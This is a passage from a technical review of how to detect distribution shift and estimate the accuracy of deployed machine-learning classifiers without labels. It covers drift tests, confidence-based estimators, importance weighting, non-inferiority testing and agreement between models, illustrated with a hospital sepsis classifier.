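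This is good evidence of drift without a measured loss, but weaker evidence that no harm occurred. The labels came from 2019 software that extracts findings from radiologists' reports and has no category for COVID-19, so the AUROC could not measure whether the classifier recognised the new disease. Kore and colleagues warn that drift can also affect automatic labels. Averages can hide changes in individual findings too. When the researchers simulated a shift towards one hospital site, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, while the scores for some findings changed more.

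In other simulations, Kore and colleagues added patients of one kind to samples of 4,000 images. The combined method detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but detected extra patients over 65 only when the increase reached 30%. They could not explain the difference. Detection also depended on sample size. With 4,000 images, the method detected the change when added men made up 40% of the sample, but with 500 images it detected none of the increases they tried. It did detect COVID-19 with 500 images, which suggests that the pandemic changed the X-rays far more than a shift in the ratio of men to women would. A small clinic might need months to collect enough images to detect a subtler change.

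A stable AUROC can also coexist with large changes in other measures. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray … Tool* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021) followed a COVID-19 classifier in 12 hospitals in Minnesota. The share of patients who were infected fell from 20.4% in the first week to 4.8% in weeks 8 to 19, while the AUROC stayed at 0.70. AUROC compares the scores of infected and uninfected patients, so a change in their proportions alone does not affect it. But if a classifier flagged 72% of infected patients and 8% of the others, the same rates as the sepsis classifier has for sepsis, this fall would raise its accuracy from 88% to 91% and cut the share of its flags that are correct from 70% to 31%. Whether that counts as harm depends on what the hospital uses the flags for. The COVID-19 classifier had also reached an AUROC of 0.80 in validation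 before deployment, and a comparison with the first week of use would not reveal the drop to 0.70.

### Detectable, relevant and harmful shifts

A shift can be detectable without affecting the model's outputs, and it can affect the outputs without worsening a given measure of performance. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, tested these properties separately on two public chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier turns an image into a representation h of 1,024 numbers, from which its last layer computes the outputs z = Wh + b. If one adds a change δ for which Wδ = 0, then

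W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b

and the outputs stay the same. Badea and colleagues added such changes in three sizes to the representations of both models. All 18 outputs stayed the same to within rounding error, so the changes could not affect accuracy. An MMD test on the representation, reduced to 64 principal components, nevertheless raised an alarm in all six cases. The same test on the five outputs that they studied raised none.

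They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, using ten kinds of change, such as blur, noise and rotation, at three strengths each. Each test compared 200 altered images with 200 unaltered ones from a separate reference set. Across both models, the test on the representation raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on the outputs in 52%. Both tests had false alarm rates of 3% to 7%. In a typical case, about 87% of the change in the representation, measured by squared distance, lay in directions that had no effect on the five outputs.

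Badea and colleagues tested which signals predicted harm, measured as the rise in the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). For each signal, they fitted a simple formula on nine kinds of image change in one model, then used it to predict the harm from the tenth kind in the other model. They later repeated this for losses in AUROC and F1, a score that combines precision with the share of true cases found. The table gives each signal's prediction error divided by that of a baseline that always predicts the average harm seen in fitting, so values below 1 are better than the baseline.

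| Signal | Brier score | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change in probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Mean change in outputs before conversion to probabilities | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| MMD on the representation | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Mean change in pixels | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Change in the estimated share of high-error images | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

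For the Brier score, the signals based on probabilities or outputs in this table significantly beat both this baseline and another that used only the strength of the alteration. The signal based on the representation did not, although its test had detected nearly every alteration. But for AUROC and F1, MMD on the representation had the lowest error, and the mean change in probabilities did worse than the baseline. A monitor can therefore be informative about one kind of harm and misleading about another. The AUROC and F1 results are tentative because Badea and colleagues did not test them for significance. The comparison was also not a fair test of the estimated share of high-error images, because the underlying model explained at most 8% of the variation in errors.

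The image changes were artificial. Both classifiers also fell short of the quality threshold that Badea and colleagues had set in advance, so the team repeated the experiment with two other networks that exceeded it. The representation test again raised an alarm for all six harmless changes, and the output test for none. When the researchers shifted the outputs instead, the output test detected all four of the larger shifts and the representation test detected none, even though the Brier score got worse. Monitoring only the representation can therefore raise alarms for harmless changes and miss harmful ones.

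### Sales forecasts

*A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, 2022) monitored forecasts of each product's average daily unit sales at each location over a week. Actual sales were known a week later, so drift could be compared with forecast error. The three data sets contained between about 332,000 and 13.5 million product-location combinations. At the 5% level, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.0033 is significant in the smallest data set, as is a distance of 0.0005 in the largest.

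In the study by Eck and colleagues, every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was highly significant, but none corresponded to a change that mattered in practice. In the smallest data set, for example, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the forecasts on 20 March 2022 and those at training time was 0.065. This difference was overwhelmingly statistically significant, but the distribution had kept much the same shape and the forecast error remained stable. The researchers therefore also used the Bhattacharyya coefficient, a measure of overlap that equals 1 for identical distributions. For the forecasts, it varied much less from day to day than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance.

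The researchers had hoped to find a drift measure that gave early warning of worse forecasts. But the data covered less than a month, the models were newly trained, and forecast error never changed much. The study therefore shows that significant drift can be harmless, but it could not test whether drift would have preceded a real loss of accuracy.

### The case for monitoring inputs

The case for input monitoring does not depend on an alarm meaning lost accuracy. Kore and colleagues argue that when labels are late or expensive, an alarm can indicate when they are worth paying for. It can also reveal that an existing accuracy check is out of date. In a case modelled on one of theirs, a hospital labels the results of 90 men and 10 women every month to match its patient mix. If the classifier is wrong about 8% of men and 20% of women, the measured error is 9.2%. If the patient mix reverses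 but the hospital keeps labelling 90 men and 10 women, the measured error stays at 9.2% while the true error rises to 18.8%. A test on the patients' sex would detect the change without labels.

Input monitoring can also catch faults directly, such as the Mayo Clinic's unfamiliar laboratory code or, in an example from Eck and colleagues, factory sensors that start reporting in a different unit. When a new disease appears in a classifier's inputs, or conditions arise that its developers never tested, there may be no relevant accuracy figure. The inputs are then the only early evidence that something has changed.

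False alarms mainly create unnecessary work. In the experiments of Sethi and Kantardzic, each alarm triggered a request for labels to check whether accuracy had really fallen. On a data set of phishing websites, a detector that compared feature distributions raised four alarms, two of them false, and needed labels for 21.3% of the data. A detector that counted the inputs near the classifier's decision boundary needed labels for 5.3%, and its final accuracy was only about a point lower. Sethi and Kantardzic add that frequent false alarms make experts lose trust in a system, and that attackers can provoke alarms to run up labelling costs. These problems are most serious where every alarm triggers expensive labelling or retraining, and less serious where someone can check the likely causes in a few minutes.

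### What an input alarm justifies

An alarm is reason enough to look for the cause of the change. Badea and colleagues recommend checking the imaging settings, preprocessing, mix of devices and origin of the data. They would return to an earlier model, recalibrate or send cases for human review only if evidence from the outputs, later labels or a rule set in advance supports it. If the check uncovers a fault, such as a sensor that records in the wrong unit, the team can fix it without knowing how much it reduced accuracy. The lack of an alarm does not mean that accuracy has held, as the dialysis patients showed.

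If the cause is a new group of patients or a condition that the original test did not cover, the team needs labels to find out whether the model still works. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to distinguish old from new data, labelling the inputs it most confidently identifies as new, and checking the deployed model on them. These inputs show the change most clearly, but the model's accuracy on them is not its overall accuracy. If they make up 2% of admissions and the model gets half of them wrong, they contribute only one percentage point to its overall error rate.

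## Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Until labels arrive, a hospital can estimate its classifier's accuracy from the classifier's confidence. Methods differ in how they convert confidence into an accuracy estimate, but each assumes that some relation measured on the source data still holds in deployment.

### Average confidence and difference of confidences

A neural network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The largest probability is its confidence c(x) in its answer for input x. *Average confidence* is the mean over n deployment inputs:

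estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ)

The estimate is correct if the model is calibrated on the deployment data. Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers usually recalibrate them first by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant T. A T above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the predicted class. Developers choose T on labelled source data, so it may be wrong for the deployment data.

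Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, explain why average confidence tends to overestimate accuracy. If a classifier gives a patient an 80% probability of sepsis, this method estimates an expected error of 0.2, the distance between the output and the classifier's own answer. Every other answer is at least as far away, so a classifier that starts to flag patients wrongly but confidently still gets a low estimated error. But if it flags 25% of patients and only 10% have sepsis, at least 15% of its answers must be wrong, however confident it is. In the radar data, the error of average confidence grew with this mismatch between predicted and true class frequencies. Overestimation is only a tendency, because an underconfident classifier is more accurate than its average confidence.

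*Difference of confidences* starts from the measured source accuracy and subtracts the fall in confidence:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (mean source confidence − mean deployment confidence)

The formula assumes that the model is overconfident by the same number of points in deployment as on the source data. If overconfidence grows after a shift, the estimate is too high. When recalibration has already made mean source confidence equal to source accuracy, the formula reduces to average confidence. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula with these signs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives the confidence term the opposite sign, so that falling confidence would reduce the estimated error.

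### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence*, or ATC, which counts inputs instead of averaging over them. Each output first gets a score s(x). The score can be the confidence or the negative entropy Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and falls as the probability spreads over more classes. Next, choose a threshold t on the labelled source data so that

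share of source inputs with s(x) < t = source error rate

Then apply the same threshold to the deployment inputs:

estimated accuracy = share of deployment inputs with s(x) ≥ t

Some answers that score below the threshold t are right, and some that score above it are wrong. These two groups are the same size on the source data, because ATC chooses t so that the number of scores below it equals the number of errors. ATC's accuracy estimate is correct in deployment if the two groups are still the same size there. The probabilities do not need to be calibrated, but the relation between scores and errors has to stay stable.

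Suppose the hospital's sepsis classifier had an accuracy of 0.90 and a mean confidence of 0.93 on the source data, and its mean confidence has since fallen to 0.86. The threshold that had 10% of source scores below it now has 23% of deployment scores below it. The methods give three different answers:

| Method | Calculation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Mean deployment confidence | 0.86 |
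| Difference of confidences | 0.90 − (0.93 − 0.86) | 0.83 |
| ATC | 1 − 0.23 | 0.77 |

All three estimates are below the hospital's accuracy limit of 88%. If the limit were 85%, average confidence would not justify an alarm, but the other two estimates would. The model's outputs alone are not enough to tell which estimate is closest to the true accuracy.

Garg and colleagues proved that ATC is exact, given enough data, in a simple artificial setting. The classifier uses one feature that always indicates the right answer and another that is only correlated with it, as grass is with cows in photographs. If nothing changes except the strength of that correlation, ATC still gives the true accuracy. But it can overestimate accuracy if the reliable feature takes a narrower range of values in deployment. They also proved that no method works for every kind of shift, for reasons related to concept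 shift.

### What the 2022 comparison found

In the same paper, Garg and colleagues compared the methods on image and text classifiers whose true accuracy they knew. The table gives the mean estimation error in percentage points after temperature scaling, with negative entropy as ATC's score. "Unseen kinds" means that the classifier learned broad categories from some kinds of object and was then tested on others. For example, it might learn "boat" from canoes and then have to recognise ferries.

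| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, newly collected or in other styles | 6.02 | 5.76 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet photographs, artificially corrupted | 8.51 | 7.90 | 4.89 |
| Satellite images | 12.84 | 4.45 | 2.72 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.59 |
| Living things, unseen kinds | 26.11 | 25.73 | 11.39 |
| Objects, unseen kinds | 29.87 | 29.31 | 18.26 |

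ATC had the lowest error in every row, and its error of 0.80 points made it the standard baseline for later papers. That figure depended partly on the choice of score. Using confidence instead of entropy raised the error on the same ImageNet shifts to 2.17 points, but lowered it on the corrupted photographs from 4.89 to 2.53. A hospital would have to choose between the scores without labels to check which works better on its data.

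The errors on unseen kinds are too large for most practical purposes. With an error of 18 points, the true accuracy could be 70% when the estimate is 88%. Developers also need the estimate most on unseen kinds, because the original test did not cover them.

### Estimating the whole confusion matrix

Accuracy can hide errors that matter to a hospital, such as missed sepsis cases. *Confidence-based performance estimation* (CBPE) uses calibrated probabilities to estimate the whole confusion matrix. Suppose a patient's calibrated risk of sepsis is r. If the classifier flags the patient, CBPE adds r to the expected number of true positives and 1 − r to the expected number of false positives. If the classifier clears the patient, CBPE adds r to the expected number of false negatives and 1 − r to the expected number of true negatives.

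Suppose the classifier flags 200 of this month's 1,000 patients, with a mean risk of 55%, and clears 800, with a mean risk of 4%. The estimated matrix is:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 110 | 90 |
| Cleared | 32 | 768 |

Estimated accuracy is (110 + 768)/1,000 = 87.8%, just below the hospital's limit. Precision is 110/200 = 55%, and sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the classifier flags, is 110/142 = 77%. F1 is 64%. Repeating the calculation at every possible threshold gives an estimate of AUROC.

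CBPE estimates accuracy by averaging the calibrated probability that each answer is correct, so it shares the weakness of average confidence. If the true risk among flagged patients is 40% instead of the estimated 55%, CBPE overstates precision by 15 points, and the error can't be detected from the estimate alone. Chance adds a smaller error. Even with perfect calibration, accuracy on 1,000 independent patients would vary around its expected value with a standard deviation of up to 0.9 percentage points.

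### Weighting the source data

Under covariate shift, a hospital can also reuse its labelled source data directly by giving more weight to inputs that have become more common. With p and q as the source and deployment distributions of the inputs, as before, the weight is

w(x) = P_deployment(x) / P_source(x) = q(x)/p(x)

and the estimated accuracy is the weighted share of source inputs that the model got right:

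estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × [1 if the model is right about xᵢ, otherwise 0]

When the hospital's share of older patients rises from 30% to 60%, each younger source patient gets a weight of 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 and each older one a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2. The weighted accuracy is 0.4 × 93% + 0.6 × 83% = 87%, which is correct if only the age mix changed.

Real records have too many features for a simple table of frequencies. A common solution is to train a classifier to distinguish deployment records from source records, much as in a classifier two-sample test. If it gives x a probability r(x) of coming from deployment, then

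w(x) = (n_source / n_deployment) × r(x) / (1 − r(x))

This works only if P(Y|X) has stayed the same and every kind of deployment input also occurs in the source data. Weighting cannot make up for a group missing from the source sample. If a group is merely rare, the estimate is unreliable because a few records carry most of the weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how much information remains. It is 700 when 300 of the 1,000 source records are from older patients, but only about 28 when 10 are.

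Garg and colleagues tested a simpler version that groups inputs by confidence and weights each group by its frequency in the new data. Its estimation error was 6.50 points on the natural ImageNet shifts. The method ignores everything about an input except the model's confidence, so it cannot distinguish an older patient from a younger one with the same score. The result also varied with the number of groups and how they were drawn.

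Recalibration under covariate shift combines weighting with CBPE. Suppose that among source patients for whom the classifier is 80% confident, half are under 65, and the classifier is correct for 90% of the younger patients and 70% of the older ones. The average is 80%, so the classifier is calibrated at this confidence on the source data. After the influx, older patients make up 78% of that group and only 74% of the answers are right, although no patient's risk has changed. Recalibration corrects for this by weighting the source records by w(x), fitting a new calibration curve to them, and applying the curve to the deployment outputs before averaging. The estimate still depends on the quality of the weights, but it uses the current outputs and can include a full confusion matrix.

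Under label shift, the weights depend on the label instead and equal q(y)/p(y). For the hospital's outbreak, each source patient with sepsis counts 0.3/0.1 = 3 times and each of the others counts 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 times, which gives the correct accuracy of 86%. The hospital can estimate the new share of sepsis with black-box shift detection.

*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) uses such weights to estimate how badly calibrated a model has become, which would indicate whether its average confidence is trustworthy. On image collections with artificially changed class frequencies, the estimates tracked the calibration error calculated with labels. They improved when the researchers used the true class weights instead of estimated ones. Both kinds of weighting give wrong answers if the hospital misjudges which kind of shift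 has occurred.

### Dispersion and gradient scores

A classifier that labels almost every photograph "dog" with 95% confidence has a high average confidence, but unless nearly all the photographs show dogs, it has probably failed. Dispersion scores therefore measure how widely the answers spread over the classes. Deng and colleagues compared 12 scores based on confidence, dispersion or both. They favour the nuclear norm, which starts from a matrix P with a row of probabilities for each of n inputs and a column for each of k classes. The score is

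(sum of the singular values of P) / √(min(n, k) × n)

With two classes, the score is 1 if the model is certain of every answer and splits its answers evenly between the classes. It is 0.71 if the model is certain but always picks the same class, and 0.5 if it gives each class a 50% probability every time.

For each model, Deng and colleagues measured how well a straight line related each score to true accuracy across many altered sets of images. The average R², where 1 is a perfect fit, was 0.98 for the nuclear norm, 0.89 for ATC and 0.86 for average confidence. ATC did slightly better than the nuclear norm on photographs with realistic fog, flash and blur.

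A high R² shows that score and accuracy move together, but converting the score into an accuracy estimate requires fitting a line on labelled data from other shifts, and that line may not fit the new one. Garg and colleagues tested this with difference of confidences on images of living things. They fitted a line on altered images of familiar kinds and applied it to unseen kinds. The line reduced the estimation error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without one.

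The nuclear norm also depends on the true class frequencies. A model that is certain and right about every patient would score 0.89 if 10% of patients had sepsis and 0.98 if 30% did. Deng and colleagues found that scores combining confidence and dispersion became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as frequent as the most common one, and in the hospital's source data that ratio is 0.11. Average confidence and difference of confidences stayed closely related to accuracy at every level of imbalance they tested.

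Gradient scores measure how strongly training on the new data would change the model. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) gives each deployment input a provisional label, which is the model's own answer if its confidence exceeds 50% and a random class otherwise. The method then computes the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to the last layer's weights and uses the gradient's size as the score. A large gradient suggests low accuracy.

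Xie and colleagues found that, on average across 11 image benchmarks, this score was more closely related to accuracy than eight earlier ones. Its average R² was above 0.99 on altered images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but 0.61 on office objects photographed in different settings. On the office images, raising the 50% limit to 80% reduced R² from 0.67 to 0.11 for one network. With only two classes, the chosen class always has a probability of at least 50%, so a sepsis classifier would practically never get the random labels that made the score more robust. As with the nuclear norm, the user needs labelled data to convert the score into an accuracy.

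### Calibrating each class separately

A single correction for all answers can match the classifier's overall accuracy but be wrong for each kind of answer. On the hospital's source data, the classifier is correct for 50% of the patients it flags and 96.7% of those it clears. Suppose its mean confidence is 80% for flags and 95% for clearances. Its overall mean confidence is then 93%, and subtracting three points matches its accuracy of 90%. If the share of flags rises from 14.4% to 25% while the accuracy of each kind of answer stays the same, overall accuracy falls to 85%. Difference of confidences estimates 88.4%, which is above the hospital's limit. Correcting flags and clearances separately gives the correct figure of 85%.

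*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, an open-source tool based on this idea. It fits a separate temperature, confidence correction or ATC threshold for each predicted class. The full version, MOVAL Ensemble, averages the calibrated probabilities from three estimators. The researchers tested the approach on six tasks and 6,572 test settings. Three tasks were classification and three were segmentation, which means marking the pixels of a scan that belong to an organ or a lesion.

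For the classification tasks, the table compares MOVAL Ensemble with the best existing method for each measure. The figures are mean estimation errors in percentage points.

| Measure | Best existing method | MOVAL Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.86 | 3.09 |
| AUROC | 10.33 | 8.08 |
| F1 | 20.63 | 14.81 |
| Sensitivity | 19.37 | 15.84 |
| Precision | 27.32 | 24.10 |

The accuracy estimates are good enough to be useful in many settings. In the seven tests on skin images from institutions other than the one that supplied the training data, uncorrected average confidence was off by 20.8 points on average, ATC by 8.3 and MOVAL Ensemble by 3.9. For segmentation, the error in estimated F1 fell from 7.05 to 3.44 points on two-dimensional heart scans and from 16.13 to 7.74 on three-dimensional scans of the prostate and brain.

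Estimates of precision are far less reliable than estimates of accuracy. With an error of 24 points, an estimated precision of 55% could mean that anywhere from about a third to four fifths of the flags are correct. Li and colleagues regard their precision estimates as only a rough guide when the positive class is very rare or its frequency has changed, and recommend checking them against a modest labelled sample. In the classification results, estimates of F1 and sensitivity are also far less reliable than those of accuracy, so a small error in estimated accuracy is little evidence that the other estimates are close.

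Changed class frequencies can still cause large errors. When the researchers tested image classifiers on only the two rarest of ten classes, class-wise correction reduced the error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for the estimate to be of much use. Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for acquisition shifts, such as a new scanner or imaging protocol, and warn against relying on it when the patient population or the meaning of the labels has changed. That warning would apply to both the hospital's influx of older patients and its early use of antibiotics.

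The evidence is also narrower than the number of settings suggests. Of the 197 shifts in the classification tests, 190 were artificial corruptions of small photographs. The combination of estimators in the ensemble varied by task and measure, so a hospital with a new task would have to choose its own. Fitting the corrections with about 60 labelled source examples per class gave stable results. Li and colleagues recommend manual review or extra labels when estimated performance drops below the acceptable level, when different confidence scores give very different estimates, or when the estimated class frequencies differ greatly from those in the source data.

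### Testing whether accuracy fell beyond a margin

Accuracy may be below 88% even when the estimate is 89%, because both the estimate and the original test result have sampling error. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses estimated correctness in a statistical test. The method computes 12 signals from each output, including the confidence, the entropy and the gap between the two highest logits. A logistic regression, fitted on a separate labelled source sample, converts these signals into a probability that the answer is right. The filter applies this regression to the original test data and to the deployment data, then compares the mean probabilities.

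The comparison is a non-inferiority test, a type that medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. If μ_source and μ_deployment are the mean probabilities of being right and m is the largest acceptable drop, the null hypothesis is

μ_deployment < μ_source − m

The suitability filter reports "suitable" only if the data reject this hypothesis, and "inconclusive" otherwise, so it tends to report "inconclusive" when the sample is small. A two-sample test for changed inputs instead assumes by default that nothing has changed, so it tends not to raise an alarm on a small sample.

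The test statistic is the estimated mean in deployment minus the estimated mean on the source data, plus the margin, all divided by the standard error of the difference. Suppose the estimated accuracy is 90% on the source data and 89% in deployment, the margin is two percentage points, and the individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.15. With 1,000 records in each sample, the statistic is (−0.01 + 0.02)/0.0067 = 1.5, which is below the 1.64 required at the 5% level, so the result is inconclusive. With 2,000 records in each, it is 2.1, and the filter marks the classifier as suitable.

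The false alarm logic is reversed here too. A false positive means that the filter approves a model whose accuracy has fallen too far, and the 5% level limits how often this happens only if the estimated probabilities are calibrated on both data sets. Otherwise the user has to correct the margin:

m′ = m + δ_source − δ_deployment

where δ is estimated minus true accuracy. If the filter overestimates deployment accuracy by three points and is correct on the source data, a margin of two points becomes −1, so the estimated accuracy would have to rise by at least a point. Measuring δ_deployment takes some labels from deployment.

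Pouget and colleagues tested the filter without this correction and with a margin of zero, on satellite images, microscope images of cells, and online comments. On satellite images from new periods and places, 91.9% of its decisions were right and its false positive rate was 1.8%. In nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images, it never approved a model whose accuracy had dropped by more than three points. When accuracy had risen by more than three points, it approved the model at least 80% of the time. When the change was smaller, it approved some models whose accuracy had dropped and failed to approve some whose accuracy had risen.

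Those experiments reuse 46 sets of user data and three trained models in different combinations, so they amount to far fewer than 29,000 independent trials. They also involve only covariate shift. Pouget and colleagues exclude label shift, such as the hospital's outbreak, and note that a test of average accuracy is unsuitable where any single mistake can be critical.

### Regression and signal processing

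A regression model predicts a number, such as next week's sales, and has no class probabilities to average. If it also gives a variance for each prediction, the mean variance estimates the mean squared error, provided the predictions are unbiased and the variances are calibrated. A developer can also train a second model on labelled source data to predict the size of the first model's errors, then average its predictions over the deployment inputs. Both estimates fail if the relation between inputs and errors changes.

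Some signals provide a partial check of their own. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, consider networks that estimate how a radio channel distorts a phone's signal. The phone sends pilots, signals that the base station already knows. The monitor hides some pilots from the network, has it estimate the channel there from the others, and compares the estimates with the noisy measurements:

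estimated error = mean squared difference − estimated noise variance

The subtraction is valid because independent noise adds its own variance to the squared difference. Unlike a confidence score, this method checks the model against something measured in deployment. But it covers only the hidden pilots, and the user may care about something other than squared error. In simulations where channel conditions kept switching, choosing between estimators by this measure lost 33% to 39% of data blocks, while using a conventional estimator throughout lost 16% to 17%.

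For radar detectors, Zang and colleagues replace average confidence with a method that uses the class frequencies from training. It assigns labels to the detector's outputs in those proportions, choosing the assignment with the smallest total distance between outputs and labels, and takes the mean distance as the estimated error. In the hospital example, suppose 10% of source patients had sepsis, but the classifier now flags 25% of patients and is 90% confident in every answer. The method can assign the label "sepsis" to only 10% of patients, so it treats the other flags as probable errors. It estimates accuracy at 78%, while average confidence gives 90%. On measured radar data, this method and a version with an ATC-like threshold outperformed existing methods at varying degrees of shift. Both assume that class frequencies have barely changed. If an outbreak had raised the share of sepsis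 to 25%, the method would count correct flags as errors.

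## Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

A hospital can train its sepsis classifier twice, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The two networks will make different predictions for some patients, and the hospital can count those patients without labels. If the networks disagree on 12% of this month's patients, a simple rule estimates that each network's error rate for the month is also 12%.

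### Why disagreement can equal error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, named this rule the generalization disagreement equality, and some later papers call it generalized disagreement equality. It is not obvious that the rule should hold, because two networks that each misclassify 12% of patients could disagree on none of them, if they make the same mistakes, or on 24%, if they share none.

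In one test, the researchers trained 100 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. When only the starting weights differed, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. When the networks learned from different photographs, the figures were 34.1% and 35.4%. Networks that share their training data tend to disagree slightly less often than they err. Across the researchers' experiments, the error of such networks was typically between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement, so 12% disagreement would suggest an error of 12% to 16%.

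The explanation lies in calibration. Imagine that the hospital trains its network many times with different seeds, and let q be the share of these networks that flag a given patient. The collection is an ensemble, and q is its confidence that the patient will develop sepsis. Suppose the ensemble is calibrated, so that among all patients with the same q, a share q really do develop sepsis. Two randomly chosen networks disagree about such a patient if one flags and the other clears:

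P(disagree) = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

A single network is wrong if it clears a patient who develops sepsis or flags one who does not:

P(wrong) = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

At q = 0.9, both probabilities are 18%. Since they are equal at every q, they are also equal on average over all patients. In a calibrated ensemble, one can therefore estimate the error rate by using a second network's answers in place of the labels. The argument extends to more than two classes. Jiang and colleagues also proved that the gap between average error and average disagreement is at most the ensemble's calibration error, summed over the classes. Their proof applies to averages over many networks, and they could not fully explain why a single pair works almost as well.

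### The objection from calibration

The method requires the ensemble to be calibrated on the hospital's deployment data. Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that this makes the method circular, because checking calibration requires labels from deployment, and a hospital that had them could measure accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

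The hospital also cannot assume that calibration carries over from the source data. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds photographs of the same classes from another collection. On both datasets, calibration was worse for images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The theory is therefore least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when a user most needs it. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the measured calibration does not explain why.

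Kirsch and Gal also show that the expected disagreement equals the error that the ensemble's own probabilities predict. For the patient with q = 0.9, the predicted accuracy is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so the predicted error is 18%. Estimating accuracy from disagreement therefore relies on the ensemble's confidence, and it fails in the same way as average confidence. If a change in record-keeping hid the signs of sepsis, only 2% of the networks might flag any given patient even though 30% of patients develop it. Two networks would then disagree about 4% of patients, but each would misclassify about 31%.

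The rule does hold under some shifts. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture and tested them on photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For networks pretrained on a large general image collection, the rule held approximately except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, ATC estimated accuracy better than disagreement did.

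### Agreement-on-the-line

A different method does not need agreement to equal accuracy. Earlier research had found that if one plots many models' accuracy on source data against their accuracy on shifted data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Finding that line takes labels from the shifted data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, discovered that for neural networks, the agreement rates of pairs of models often lie on nearly the same line, and agreement needs no labels. The method works as follows:

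1. Take several networks trained for the same task. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled source data, and each pair's agreement on the source inputs and on the deployment inputs.
2. Convert every rate r to Φ⁻¹(r), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and makes the points fit a line better.
3. Fit a line through the pairs: Φ⁻¹(deployment agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.
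4. If the points lie close to the line, apply it to a network's source accuracy: estimated accuracy = Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b).

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of source inputs and 77.4% of deployment inputs, and another pair agrees on 96% and 88%, respectively. After Φ⁻¹ is applied to these rates, the line through the two points has a slope of about 0.9 and an intercept of about −0.4. For a network with a source accuracy of 95%, Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645. The line gives 0.9 × 1.645 − 0.4 ≈ 1.08, so the estimated deployment accuracy is Φ(1.08), or about 86%.

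Baek and colleagues tested more than 20 shifts, most of them with at least 150 networks of many designs. The table compares the two lines for some of these shifts.

| Shift | Accuracy: slope, intercept | Agreement: slope, intercept | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to new photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.84, −0.22 | 0.86, −0.21 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to new photographs (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.77, −0.29 | 0.84, −0.23 | 0.996 |
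| CIFAR-10 to artificial fog | 0.83, −0.23 | 0.87, −0.24 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.95, −0.16 | 0.95, −0.12 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.70, −0.04 | 0.41, −0.09 | 0.42 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 0.37, 0.05 | 0.38, 0.08 | 0.23 |

Where the pattern held, the mean estimation error was at most two percentage points, but individual estimates can be further off. For example, the two CIFAR-10.2 lines have significantly different slopes and give 84% and 88% for a network with 95% source accuracy.

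On the wildlife and tissue images, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line well, and the method was less accurate than elsewhere, though it still beat its competitors. A low R² for agreement is a useful warning that the estimates may be less accurate, because the user can compute it without labels. The tissue images, which come from several hospitals, are the closest of these examples to a medical deployment.

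The other exception is random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and several other traditional models, whose accuracies fell on one line and agreement rates on a different one. A hospital whose sepsis classifier is a random forest therefore has no good reason to trust the method, even if the agreement rates fit a line well.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

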